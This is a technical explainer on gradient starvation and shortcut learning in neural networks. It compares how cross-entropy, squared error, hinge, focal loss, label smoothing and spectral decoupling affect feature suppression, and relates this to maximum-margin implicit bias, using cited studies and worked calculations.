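The theorem covers two features in a linearized network trained with cross-entropy and weight decay, where feature 1 is the stronger. Each feature belongs mainly to one example or block of examples. Feature 1 has a weight close to 1 in the first block and a small weight δ in the second, while feature 2 has a weight of −δ in the first and close to 1 in the second. The sign is negative because singular directions must be perpendicular. Feature 2 therefore slightly lowers the margins of the first block while raising those of the second.

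The proof also assumes that weight decay is small compared with the squared strengths. The margins at the optimum are then large and the dual variables small, so the paper replaces log(1 − a) with −a. It first solves the problem without overlap, then calculates the first-order effect of a small δ.

A direct calculation with the exact loss gives the same sign without that replacement. To first order in δ, the derivative equals −δ times a positive factor times

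r₂(1 − r₂) − r₁(1 − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are now the residual weights of the two blocks when there is no overlap. Feature 1 is stronger, so its block has the larger margin and the smaller residual weight. Both residual weights are below one half, which makes the difference positive and the derivative negative.

The theorem establishes the direction of the effect but not its size, which can be small. For two examples with δ = 0.1, κ = 0.01 and s₂ = 1, the response to feature 2 at the exact optimum is 3.01 when s₁ = 1 and 2.85 when s₁ = 4. Quadrupling feature 1's strength lowers the response to feature 2 by only about 5 percent.

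Stronger overlap has a larger effect. The paper illustrates this with two training examples in which feature 1 has weights of 0.8 and 0.6 and feature 2 has weights of −0.6 and 0.8. As s₁ rises from 2 to 6 with s₂ fixed at 2, the response to feature 1 grows and the response to feature 2 shrinks. For κ = 0.1, solving for the optimum shows the response to feature 2 falling from 0.53 to 0.36, or about a third. The margins of both examples also rise, from 2.65 each to 4.77 and 4.02. Starvation in this sense can therefore occur even when the network is more confident on every training example.

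The paper says the same reasoning extends to more than two features, taken in pairs, but the theorem covers only two. It also does not establish whether a response ever reaches zero. In both numerical examples, the network still uses feature 2.

### An optimum has no memory of the order of learning

*Gradient Starvation* introduces the phenomenon as a sequence in which the network learns one feature first and the others then lose their gradient. Theorem 2 compares the optima of two training problems that differ in the strength of feature 1, so it does not describe this sequence.

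In a linearized network with weight decay, the loss has a single minimum, and gradient descent with a suitable learning rate reaches it from any starting point. The order in which features are learned therefore doesn't affect the final solution, so the theorem cannot explain how an early lead becomes permanent. The features still affect each other through the residual weights at the optimum, but this doesn't require one feature to be learned before another.

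The dual equation doesn't fill this gap, although it contains a time derivative. Its variables follow a different path from the network's parameters, and according to the paper only the end points must agree, so a delay in the dual variables isn't evidence of a delay in training. The 2018 theorem follows the weights themselves and applies at the moment training stops. It doesn't require weight decay, and it allows the hidden layer to change.

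Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, likewise note that the 2021 paper does not explicitly show gradients diminishing during training. Their experiments provide evidence of suppression but do not establish the mechanism. They trained networks on images in which fine texture identifies the class, such as those of tissue samples and fabrics, and found that the networks relied mostly on coarse patterns of light and shade. Removing the coarsest patterns from both training and test images improved accuracy by up to 10 percent. Across four networks and three of the datasets, accuracy rose in 10 of 12 cases.

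Removing the competing coarse patterns led the networks to use fine detail more, which is close to the control needed to support a claim of suppression. Şirin and colleagues attribute the change to gradient starvation, but they measured accuracy and reliance on each pattern, not the gradients. Removing coarse patterns could also help by removing misleading background variation. A direct test would track the residual weights and the gradient for fine detail during training, with and without the coarse patterns.

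### The two-moon experiment

In the main illustration in *Gradient Starvation*, a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units learns to separate two classes of points in a plane. Each class forms a crescent, and the two crescents interlock. In one arrangement, no straight line can divide the classes, and the network learns a curved boundary that follows the crescents and uses both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opens a gap of 0.1 between the classes and makes a straight boundary possible.

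After this small change, the network separates the classes almost entirely by the horizontal coordinate and largely ignores the vertical one. The training loss is close to zero, but the boundary passes so near some points that a small disturbance could push them across it. A curved boundary would leave more room. The paper also plots the responses to two of the features defined by its theory, and one rises while the other falls when the gap opens.

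The networks trained for 10,000 steps on the full dataset, and the published boundaries are averages over ten runs with different points and initial weights. Weight decay, dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) and batch normalization (which rescales the activity of hidden units) did not restore the curved boundary. Neither did longer training, a different optimizer, other architectures or a change of coordinates. A penalty on the size of the logits, called spectral decoupling, did produce a curved boundary.

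The pattern fits the informal account of starvation. Once the horizontal coordinate classifies every point confidently, the residual weights are small and little gradient remains to bend the boundary. When the classes are not linearly separable, a straight boundary misclassifies some points, and their residual weights stay large until the network also uses the vertical coordinate.

The experiment tests Theorem 2 less directly. Moving the points changes the classification problem, including which directions count as features, whereas the theorem concerns a change in one feature's strength with the rest held fixed. The paper also states that all its experiments use networks in the feature-learning regime, while the theorem assumes a linearized network. Finally, the boundary after 10,000 steps cannot show where unlimited training would lead, which is a question about maximum-margin classifiers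 when the loss is cross-entropy without weight decay.

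## Does the suppression depend on the loss function?

The 2018 and 2021 theorems both assume cross-entropy loss. *Gradient Starvation* treats this loss as part of the cause of starvation, and its appendix conjectures that squared error makes networks more robust by avoiding it. The two-path model above gives a reason to doubt this, since it used squared error and the weaker path still learned almost nothing. A cleaner test keeps the data and model fixed and changes only the loss.

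### Residual weights under three losses

The comparison includes logistic loss, squared error (1 − m)², and hinge loss max(0, 1 − m), where m is the margin. Hinge loss, which support vector machines use, penalizes only margins below 1. Ignoring constant factors, the residual weight under squared error is 1 − m. Under hinge loss, it is 1 for margins below 1 and 0 for margins above 1.

| Margin | Logistic | Hinge | Squared |
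|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0 | −3 |

The losses differ most on examples that the network already classifies correctly. Logistic loss keeps raising the margin, though more and more slowly, and hinge loss has no effect on it once it passes 1. Squared error reduces a margin of 2 because the residual weight is negative.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues compared how fast their two-layer network learns with hinge loss and with cross-entropy. With hinge loss and suitable initial weights, the logit grows exponentially with training time until it reaches 1, when learning stops. With cross-entropy, the logit eventually grows no faster than the logarithm of time. They concluded that hinge loss solves the task much faster because its gradient stays strong until the end. The comparison doesn't show whether the stronger gradient also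 helps the network learn a rare feature.

### One linear example, three outcomes

The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result. It keeps the data of the 2018 theorem, with feature 1 in every example of class +1 and feature 2 in a share p, but uses a simpler model. Class −1 is the mirror image, with both inputs negated, so the two classes have the same margins. The model is f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights start at zero, and each feature has size 1 where it is present. An example with feature 1 alone has margin w₁ and residual weight r₁. An example with both features has margin w₁ + w₂ and residual weight r₁₂. In continuous time,

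dw₁/dt = p·r₁₂ + (1 − p)·r₁ and dw₂/dt = p·r₁₂.

**Squared error.** Substituting 1 − m for each residual weight gives

dw₁/dt = 1 − w₁ − p·w₂ and dw₂/dt = p·(1 − w₁ − w₂).

These equations are linear, and their solution for the second weight is

w₂(t) = (p/D)·[exp(−(1 + p − D)t/2) − exp(−(1 + p + D)t/2)], where D = √(1 − 2p + 5p²).

Both exponentials shrink to zero, so w₂ does too. For p = 0.1, w₂ rises to 0.078 at t = 2.6, then falls to 0.018 by t = 20 and 0.001 by t = 50. It peaks when w₁ + w₂ reaches 1. After that, examples with both features have margins above their target of 1 and push w₂ back down, while examples with feature 1 alone continue to raise w₁. Training converges to w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, the only weights that give both kinds of example a margin of 1.

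**Hinge loss.** Both residual weights start at 1, so at first w₁ = t and w₂ = p·t. The examples with both features reach the threshold when (1 + p)·t = 1 and contribute no gradient after that. Only those examples raised w₂, so it stops at p/(1 + p), or about 0.09 for p = 0.1. The other examples keep raising w₁ until it reaches 1 at t = 1/(1 − p²), when training ends.

**Logistic loss.** Neither residual weight ever reaches zero, so both weights grow without limit. Late in training, a residual weight is approximately exp(−m), and the examples with feature 1 alone drive most of the growth in w₁. This makes exp(w₁) approximately (1 − p)·t. The equation for the second weight becomes

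dw₂/dt ≈ p·exp(−w₂)/((1 − p)·t).

Multiplying both sides by exp(w₂) and integrating gives exp(w₂) ≈ (p/(1 − p))·log t plus a constant, so w₂ grows like log log t. The next table gives numerical solutions for p = 0.1 and for the control in which feature 1 is absent from every example.

| Training time | w₁ | w₂ | w₂ without feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 | 0.38 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.67 | 6.9 |
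| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.89 | 11.5 |

At this rate, w₂ would reach 2 at about t = 10²⁶. Its size relative to w₁ falls throughout, from 0.1 at the start to 0.065 at t = 1,000,000.

Removing feature 1 raises the final value of w₂ to 1 under both squared error and hinge loss. These losses and cross-entropy therefore all produce feature suppression in the strict sense. The form of the suppression depends on how the loss stops the logit from growing. A loss that pulls every margin to one target (squared error) removes the rare feature from the final solution. A loss with a threshold (hinge) stops the feature's growth part-way, and a loss whose tail never reaches zero (cross-entropy) lets it keep growing at a negligible rate.

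The squared-error result depends on the logit being a sum of one contribution per feature. A nonlinear network can give every training example a margin of 1 and still respond strongly to feature 2 on its own. If w₂ is zero, the model fails only on examples where feature 2 appears without feature 1 or where feature 1 indicates the wrong class.

### Squared error under the 2021 definition

The conjecture in *Gradient Starvation* is nevertheless correct under that paper's own definition, which concerns responses at the optimum. For a linearized network trained on half the squared error plus weight decay, a short calculation gives

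z_j* = [s_j²/(s_j² + κ)]·Σ_i u_ij.

Under squared error, the response to feature j depends on that feature's strength, s_j, but not on the strength of any other feature. In the earlier case with two training examples, strengthening feature 1 lowered the response to feature 2 by about a third under cross-entropy. With squared error, that response stays at 0.20 as feature 1 gets stronger.

This is compatible with w₂ = 0 in the linear example because the two theories define features differently. In the 2021 theory, features are singular directions, and at p = 0.1 both directions mix the two inputs. The model responds to each direction, but their contributions to w₂ cancel exactly. Whether squared error prevents starvation therefore depends on whether "feature" means a direction in parameter space or something in the input.

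### Spectral decoupling

Spectral decoupling, the remedy that restored the curved boundary in the two-moon experiment of *Gradient Starvation*, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits, (c/2)·Σ_i f(x_i)², where c sets the penalty's strength. The informal argument is that a network can reduce an example's loss either by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. Penalizing large logits discourages the first option.

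The formal argument returns to the dual variables a_i, one per training example. Let U be the matrix of the feature weights u_ij, and S the diagonal matrix of the strengths s_j. With weight decay, the margins that correspond to a given set of dual variables are

m = (1/κ)·U·S²·Uᵀ·a.

The matrix U·S²·Uᵀ generally has entries off its diagonal, so one example's dual variable affects another example's margin. The logit penalty multiplies the parameter change by S⁻² in each singular direction, which turns the formula into

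m = (1/c)·U·S²·S⁻²·Uᵀ·a = (1/c)·U·Uᵀ·a.

The strengths cancel. If U·Uᵀ is the identity matrix, the margin of each example is a_i/c, and the dual equation becomes

da_i/dt = η·[log((1 − a_i)/a_i) − a_i/c],

which contains no other example's variable. The condition on U holds when the network has enough parameters to set the logit of every training example independently. Large networks usually do, whereas a linear model with more examples than inputs does not.

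All the dual variables now follow the same equation, so they end at the same value and every training example gets the same margin. That margin, m, solves 1/(1 + exp(m)) = c·m. For c = 0.01, m is 3.36, which corresponds to a probability of 97 percent for the correct class. The penalty in effect gives cross-entropy a finite target, as squared error has.

### Results and tuning

The paper reports large gains from the penalty in three settings.

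| Test | Ordinary training | With the logit penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, worst group | 40.35% | 83.24% |
| Colored MNIST, reversed colours | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, images altered by an attack | 30.1% | 67.7% |

On Colored MNIST, a network trained on greyscale images reached 73.0 percent, so the penalty recovered most of the possible improvement. The penalized network had still learned the colour shortcut. When the researchers removed the digits and left only reversed colours, accuracy was 9.4 percent with or without the penalty. But the penalty made the network less confident on these colour-only images, raising the entropy of its predictions (a measure of uncertainty) from zero to 0.41. Lower confidence in colour allowed the digit's shape to decide the answer when both were present.

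The researchers chose the settings for Colored MNIST using the test environment, and their search set the penalty to begin at step 450 of training. They acknowledge that having access to the test environment is unrealistic, and describe the result as a probe of whether the method can control which features a network learns. They also observe that ordinary overfitting begins at about step 450, so one might be able to choose the starting point without the test data.

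For CelebA, the researchers used a variant that penalizes the distance between the logit and a target value. They tuned four settings, a penalty strength and a target for each hair colour, and selected those that gave the best worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy fell from 94.61 to 91.64 percent. The worst group, blond men, belongs to the rarer hair colour, and separate targets can shift predictions towards that colour. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting the class imbalance, without any change in how well the network recognizes hair colour.

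In the CIFAR-10 test, an attack makes small changes to each image in the direction most likely to cause an error. Accuracy on unaltered images was 92.9 percent with the penalty and 92.8 percent without it. The researchers chose the penalty's strength using the average of accuracy on unaltered and attacked images. The experiment shows that, with the penalty, an image must change more before the network's prediction changes, but it does not identify any feature that the network had previously neglected.

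### Where the penalty cannot help

Spectral decoupling favors equal margins. In the linear example with a common and a rare feature, equal margins require w₁ = w₁ + w₂, so w₂ must be zero and the rare feature gets less weight than under cross-entropy alone. With c = 0.01, the penalized loss has a single minimum at w₁ = 3.36 and w₂ = 0, which gradient descent reaches with a small learning rate. The penalty removes starvation as the 2021 paper defines it, but not the 2018 form.

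The penalty also has little effect when every feature predicts every label perfectly. Both terms of the penalized loss then depend only on the margin, and any such loss gives the same result in the first linear model, where the weaker feature supplies a fifth of the logit. The penalty changes when the logit stops growing but not the fraction each feature contributes. In the two-path model, where one path already has a large lead, stopping at a margin of 3.36 leaves the weaker path's weight at only about 2 percent of the stronger one's.

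Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) found this kind of failure in an independent experiment, reported in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*. They made images from four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. Each block predicted the label perfectly in training. To test each block separately, they randomized the other three. A small fully connected network with spectral decoupling scored 99.1 percent on the handwritten digit and about 50 percent, or chance, on each of the others. Networks trained ordinarily or with other common regularizers also used only the digit.

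Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, tested eight methods, including spectral decoupling, on data in which the shortcuts were sometimes wrong. They used the same architecture for every method on each dataset and chose settings by validation accuracy, weighting the groups equally. On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised average accuracy across the groups from 80.3 to 88.6 percent, the highest of the eight. On Biased MNIST, where seven properties such as background colour and texture each match the digit in 70 percent of training images, it scored 41.3 percent, against 42.0 for ordinary training. On GQA-OOD, a set of questions about images, it scored 46.9 percent, against 44.8 for ordinary training.

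The CelebA and GQA-OOD scores come from single runs, so the small gain on GQA-OOD could be due to chance. On CelebA, Shrestha and colleagues found that methods that improved scores for blond people generally lowered them for people with other hair colours. They took this as a sign that the methods were shifting predictions between groups without learning the signal better.

A penalty on logits does not make hidden features more useful in general, either. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020), Kornblith, Chen and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet with nine losses and regularizers, including the same squared-logit penalty. They then froze each network and trained a new linear layer on its hidden activations to recognize other kinds of images, such as car models. Accuracy on car models was 60.3 percent with ordinary cross-entropy, 48.3 percent with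 the logit penalty and 15.3 percent with squared error.

The features that distinguish cars were thus harder to decode under either alternative loss, although the logit penalty slightly improved accuracy on ImageNet. The losses that improved ImageNet accuracy made activations for images of the same class more similar, which left less information about differences within a class. When Kornblith and colleagues retrained all the weights on the car images, the gap disappeared, and all three losses gave between 91.2 and 91.4 percent accuracy. They did not test a shortcut that fails at test time, so their results are evidence about what a network retains, but not direct evidence about which of two competing features it uses.

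### Label smoothing and focal loss

Label smoothing replaces a target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one, such as 0.95. The best logit is then the same finite value for every example, log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94. In the linear example above, this again forces w₂ to zero.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, prove a more general version for linear classifiers. They divide the inputs into a low-variance feature, which takes nearly the same value throughout a class, and a high-variance feature. As the variance of the first shrinks to zero, label smoothing removes all weight from the second, and so does Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples and their labels. But with cross-entropy and weight decay, if the high-variance feature separates the classes by a wider margin, it accounts for at least half of the squared length of the weight vector.

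They tested this on pairs of CIFAR classes, such as aeroplanes and cars, by changing one colour value in the corner pixel of each training image to reveal the label. The test images were unmarked. Logistic regression with label smoothing or Mixup relied on the pixel and had high test error at every setting, while every positive amount of weight decay they tried gave much lower error. A two-layer ReLU network showed the same pattern on handwritten digits with faint background colours that matched the label in training and were swapped at test time.

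The advantage of weight decay depends on the shortcut being faint, because a faint signal needs a large weight, which weight decay penalizes. Chidambaram and Ge note that their digit experiment needed dim colours for this reason. Under the theorem, label smoothing favours the feature that varies less, so it could even be useful on data where that is the core feature rather than the shortcut.

Focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that further reduces the influence of confident examples, has the opposite effect from these finite targets. Its common form multiplies the logistic loss by the square of one minus the probability of the correct class. In another illustrative calculation on the linear example, the residual weight at large margins is about 3·exp(−3m), compared with exp(−m) for logistic loss. The rare feature's weight still grows without limit, but only like one third of log log t,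 so starvation is more severe than under logistic loss.

The same property could help when a shortcut is sometimes wrong. Under focal loss, an example with a margin of −2 has 221 times the residual weight of one with a margin of +2, compared with 7.4 times under logistic loss. Examples that contradict the shortcut would therefore have more influence on training under focal loss. This calculation doesn't show whether the network would then learn the core feature from them or merely memorize them.

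The rare feature disappears from the linear model because every example has the same target, and different targets can restore it. If examples with both features had a target of 2 and the rest a target of 1, squared error would give w₁ = w₂ = 1. *Gradient Starvation* touches on this problem when it notes that squared error requires someone to choose a target, although some cats have more catlike features than others.

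*On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) applies a related idea to majority and minority groups. Its loss multiplies the logits by a different factor for each group. In a sufficiently large linear model, training then fits the minority and majority examples to targets of different sizes. The paper proves that the error on the worst group can become exponentially small as the model grows, even when the groups are very unequal in size. If the loss instead adds a constant to each group's logits, the error does not vanish when the groups are imbalanced and the spurious correlation is strong. Both corrections require knowing which training examples belong to the minority.

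## Why would a maximum-margin classifier use a shortcut?

Cross-entropy without weight decay gives the logit no finite target, unlike squared error and spectral decoupling, so the weights keep growing after the model classifies every training example correctly. The direction of the weight vector, meaning the proportions between the weights, can still converge. In a linear model, this direction alone determines which class each input gets, and therefore how much the model ends up relying on each feature.

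Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what that direction is. They assume that some linear classifier separates the training classes perfectly. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, with a small enough learning rate and any starting weights, then gives

w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The correction ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t, if it grows at all. Finding the shortest such vector is equivalent to fixing the length and making the smallest margin as large as possible, so ŵ points in the direction of the maximum-margin classifier.

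Late in training, each example's residual weight is close to exp(−m), where m is its margin, so an example whose margin is larger by 10 contributes about 22,000 times less to the gradient. The examples with the smallest margins, called support vectors, therefore end up supplying nearly all of the gradient. The weight vector then approaches a weighted sum of the support vectors, which is the condition that defines the maximum-margin solution.

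The training loss falls like 1/t, but for almost all datasets the distance between the weight vector's direction and its limit shrinks only like 1/log t. Halving that distance means roughly squaring the training time, for example from 10,000 steps to 100 million. Soudry and colleagues saw similar behaviour in an image network trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent, but its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because larger weights made the remaining wrong predictions more confident.

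In the earlier example with a common and a rare feature, the theorem implies that the rare feature has no weight in the limiting direction. The rare feature's weight still grows as log log t during training, an unusual case where ρ(t) grows without bound.

The direction that training converges to depends on the optimizer. On a small two-dimensional dataset, Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, had not reached the maximum-margin direction after two million epochs.

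### Networks with hidden layers

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend the result to networks whose output is multiplied by c^L when every weight is multiplied by c, such as a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms. They define the normalized margin as the smallest training margin divided by the Lth power of the weight vector's length, so that scaling up the weights cannot increase it. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases.

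The theorem guarantees less here than it does for linear models. The direction of the weights approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin (a KKT point), but this point need not be the best solution, or even a good one. The two-path model from earlier, with input strengths of 1 and 0.5, has two such points. One puts all the weight on the stronger path. The other puts all the weight on the weaker path and has half the normalized margin. Gradient descent reaches the second point only from special starting weights, such as when the stronger path starts at exactly zero.

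Lyu and Li's proof for ReLU networks covers the continuous-time limit of gradient descent, while their proof for ordinary gradient descent requires units smoother than ReLUs. Neither proof covers networks with bias terms, although the normalized margin also rose in their experiments with such networks.

### Two features without noise

A maximum-margin classifier uses a shortcut only if doing so makes the weight vector shorter, which can't happen when the only inputs are a core feature and the shortcut. Suppose both features equal ±1, the core feature always matches the label, and the shortcut matches it except in a minority fraction q of examples. With weights w_c and w_s, the majority examples have margin w_c + w_s and the minority examples have margin w_c − w_s. Both margins must be at least 1, so the shortest solution is w_c = 1 and w_s = 0.

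Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use a version of this example. They point out that gradient descent eventually relies on the core feature alone, but that it takes a very long time. With exponential loss, exp(−m), the two margins have exact solutions from zero starting weights:

w_c + w_s = log(1 + 2(1 − q)t) and w_c − w_s = log(1 + 2qt).

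| Training time (q = 0.1) | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Ratio of shortcut to core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 8.7 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.3 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The model never unlearns the shortcut. The shortcut's weight levels off at 1.10, and its influence shrinks only because the core weight keeps growing. Ahuja and colleagues prove that penalizing the variance of the output makes this influence shrink much faster. In one numerical example, the penalty brings the ratio of shortcut weight to core weight down to 0.001 or less, while ordinary training cannot get it below 0.09 in the same time.

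### How noise makes the shortcut cheap

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reach the opposite conclusion in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* by adding noise to the inputs. Each input contains a core feature equal to the label, a shortcut of size B that usually agrees with the label, and many coordinates of independent Gaussian noise. The core feature alone separates the classes perfectly, so a model can classify every input correctly without the shortcut.

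The noise gives the model another way to fit the minority examples. Suppose there are k minority examples and d noise inputs. The model can set its weights on the noise to a small multiple of the sum of the minority examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. Each minority example's noise vector has a squared length of about d, so it overlaps strongly with the sum. In high dimensions, noise vectors from different examples are nearly perpendicular, so the majority margins change much less. Raising every minority margin by e adds only about e²k/d to the squared length of the weight vector.

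The following estimate ignores the small changes to the majority margins. The shortcut contributes B·w_s to a majority margin and takes the same amount from a minority margin, so the two conditions are

w_c + B·w_s = 1 and w_c − B·w_s + e = 1.

They give B·w_s = 1 − w_c and e = 2(1 − w_c). The squared length of the whole weight vector is then

w_c² + (1 − w_c)²·(1/B² + 4k/d).

Classifying with the core feature alone takes a squared weight norm of 1. Using the shortcut plus noise takes 1/B² + 4k/d, where B is the shortcut's strength, k is the number of minority examples and d is the number of noise inputs. This is small when the shortcut is strong and minority examples are few compared with noise inputs. The maximum-margin classifier minimizes the norm by combining the two approaches, and the ratio of the core feature's contribution to the shortcut's is then also 1/B² + 4k/d. With B = 10,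 ten minority examples and 1,000 noise inputs, the core feature contributes about 0.05 and the shortcut 0.95.

Puli and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the shortcut contributes more than the core feature when k < n/10, d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n), and B > C₂·√(d/k), where n is the number of training examples and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The proof constructs a solution from the shortcut and noise and shows that it is shorter than any solution that relies at least as much on the core feature as on the shortcut. The classifier does worse than chance on new minority examples because their noise differs from the noise it memorized in training.

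Noise therefore accounts for the different conclusions. Without it, a classifier can fit the minority examples only by giving the core feature more weight than the shortcut. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that ordinary training learns only the core feature in simple cases, and they warn that a maximum-margin classifier does not solve the problem in general. They also prove that ordinary training can fail when the shortcut takes values at test time that never occurred in training. The disagreement is therefore narrower than Puli and colleagues suggest, because they report the conclusion without its restriction to simple cases.

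### Fewer parameters than examples

Researchers often blame shortcuts on overparameterization, where a model has more parameters (d) than training examples (n). Puli and colleagues argue that shortcuts don't require it, since their theorem allows d to be smaller than n. But the theorem covers only an extremely narrow range of datasets. The constants in the proof make C₁ about 5.6 million, so a dataset with a single minority example would need over 100 million examples. The permitted minority fraction also shrinks as the dataset grows.

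These constants are probably far larger than necessary. A standard approximation for large Gaussian datasets, which also accounts for variation in the majority margins, better indicates when the effect occurs. With 10,000 examples (ten of them in the minority), 1,000 noise inputs and B = 10, the core feature contributes about 0.08 to the maximum-margin solution and the shortcut about 1.4. This supports the claim that a model with far fewer parameters than examples can rely more on the shortcut than on the core feature.

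The same approximation suggests that the model in the paper's main simulation was not the maximum-margin classifier. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs, B = 10 and a minority fraction of 0.1. After training, it classified every training example correctly but only about 30 percent of minority test examples. For these settings, the approximation gives a core contribution of 0.99 and a shortcut contribution of 0.09, so the maximum-margin classifier should classify almost every minority test example correctly. The trained model's failure probably reflects unfinished convergence or the choice of optimizer.

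### Uniform margins

Puli and colleagues propose favoring equal margins instead of a large smallest margin. A core feature that determines the label can give every example the same margin, whereas a shortcut makes the margins of majority and minority examples differ. They prove that a linear model with fewer inputs than training examples uses only the core feature if its margins on all those examples are equal. With n examples, equal margins impose n equations on fewer than n weights. Using the core feature alone satisfies them all, and with random noise there is almost surely no other solution. The argument needs at least one minority example, since otherwise the core feature and the shortcut are indistinguishable.

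They test spectral decoupling and three other losses that favour equal margins:

- Marg-log adds a penalty proportional to log(1 + f²), where f is the logit, which grows more slowly for large logits.
- σ-stitch follows the logistic loss up to a chosen margin u and then mirrors it, so larger margins increase the loss again.
- σ-damp replaces the margin m in the logistic loss with m/(1 + exp(m/T)), where T is a chosen constant. This expression peaks at 0.278T, when the margin itself is 1.278T. The paper mistakenly gives 0.278T as the margin.

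Puli and colleagues also use equal margins to explain why spectral decoupling works on their linear data. They argue that the theory in *Gradient Starvation* cannot explain this, because the data violate its assumption about how features overlap.

The benchmarks were Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are a shortcut for predicting toxicity. Two of the methods compared first train an ordinary network to infer which examples are in the minority. Just Train Twice then gives those examples more weight, and Correct-n-Contrast trains a second network to represent examples of the same class similarly across inferred groups. Each cell below shows worst-group accuracy, first when the researchers used group labels to choose settings and then when they used only class labels.

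| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| Marg-log | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
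| σ-damp | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |

The advantage is clearest without group labels, where all four losses beat every alternative on all three datasets. However, each average comes from only two runs, and ordinary training on CelebA had a standard deviation of more than 9 points when group labels guided the settings. The four losses also had separate settings for each class, so part of the gain may come from correcting class imbalance, as may also be true of the earlier CelebA results for spectral decoupling.

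The theory doesn't fully explain these gains, because the benchmark networks have more parameters than training examples. Many solutions then give every example the same margin, and some of them use the shortcut. For a linear model with 1,000 examples, ten minority examples, 10,000 noise inputs and B = 10, a similar approximation gives a core contribution of about 0.01 and a shortcut contribution of about 0.9 in the shortest equal-margin solution. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that the equal-margin solution is no longer unique, and rely on experiments to show that the losses still help.

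Different combinations of learning rate and weight decay also changed the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on CelebA by more than 20 points. The best network came from epoch 13 of a run with a high learning rate, when the loss was about 0.4 in both the majority and minority groups. Puli and colleagues suggest that the high learning rate and weight decay kept the margins from growing and so acted like their loss functions. A network with a loss of 0.4 is also very far from the limit that the maximum-margin theorem describes.

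### What longer training should do

The informal account of gradient starvation describes what happens during training. Under cross-entropy, the residual weights never reach zero, so a starved feature should keep gaining strength if training continues. The maximum-margin account describes the solution that training approaches, so more training brings the model closer to it, whether that solution favours the core feature or the shortcut.

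In the two-feature example without noise, longer training helps because the shortcut's relative influence keeps falling. With enough noise inputs and few minority examples, training never eliminates the shortcut's influence, because the solution it converges to uses the shortcut. Giving minority examples more weight in the loss doesn't change that solution, as Puli and colleagues note, but removing majority examples can.

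The two accounts can also describe the same training run. In the example with a common and a rare feature, the rare feature's weight grows while its share shrinks. An experiment therefore needs to track both each feature's absolute contribution and the ratio between these contributions.

The formal definition in *Gradient Starvation* compares optima under weight decay and is closer to the maximum-margin account. Soudry and colleagues cite an earlier proof that such optima also approach the maximum-margin direction as weight decay shrinks towards zero. The two-moon experiment doesn't distinguish between the two accounts either. Longer training did not bend the boundary, which is consistent with a straight limiting boundary but also with a curved one that training approaches at a logarithmic rate.

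### Hidden-space and input-space margins

The two-moon boundary also passed very close to some training points. This can happen even if gradient descent maximizes the margin, because a margin can measure distance in a space other than the input space. In a linear model, dividing an example's margin by the length of the weight vector gives its distance from the decision boundary. In a network with hidden layers, the last layer separates hidden activations, and activations that are far apart can come from inputs that are close together.

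Suppose each example has a label y = ±1 and two inputs, x₁ = 0.05y and x₂ = y, and a fixed hidden layer multiplies x₁ by 100 and leaves x₂ unchanged. The hidden activations are then 5y and y. The maximum-margin classifier on these activations has weights in the ratio 5 to 1 and puts every example 5.1 units from the boundary. In terms of the original inputs, the same classifier computes 500x₁ + x₂, and every example is only 0.052 units from the boundary. A classifier that maximized the distance in input space would rely mainly on x₂ and put every example 1.0 units away.

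A faint shortcut can therefore dominate once the hidden layers amplify it. The network's predictions are confident and its hidden representations of the classes are far apart, but a small change to the shortcut feature in the input can reverse the prediction.

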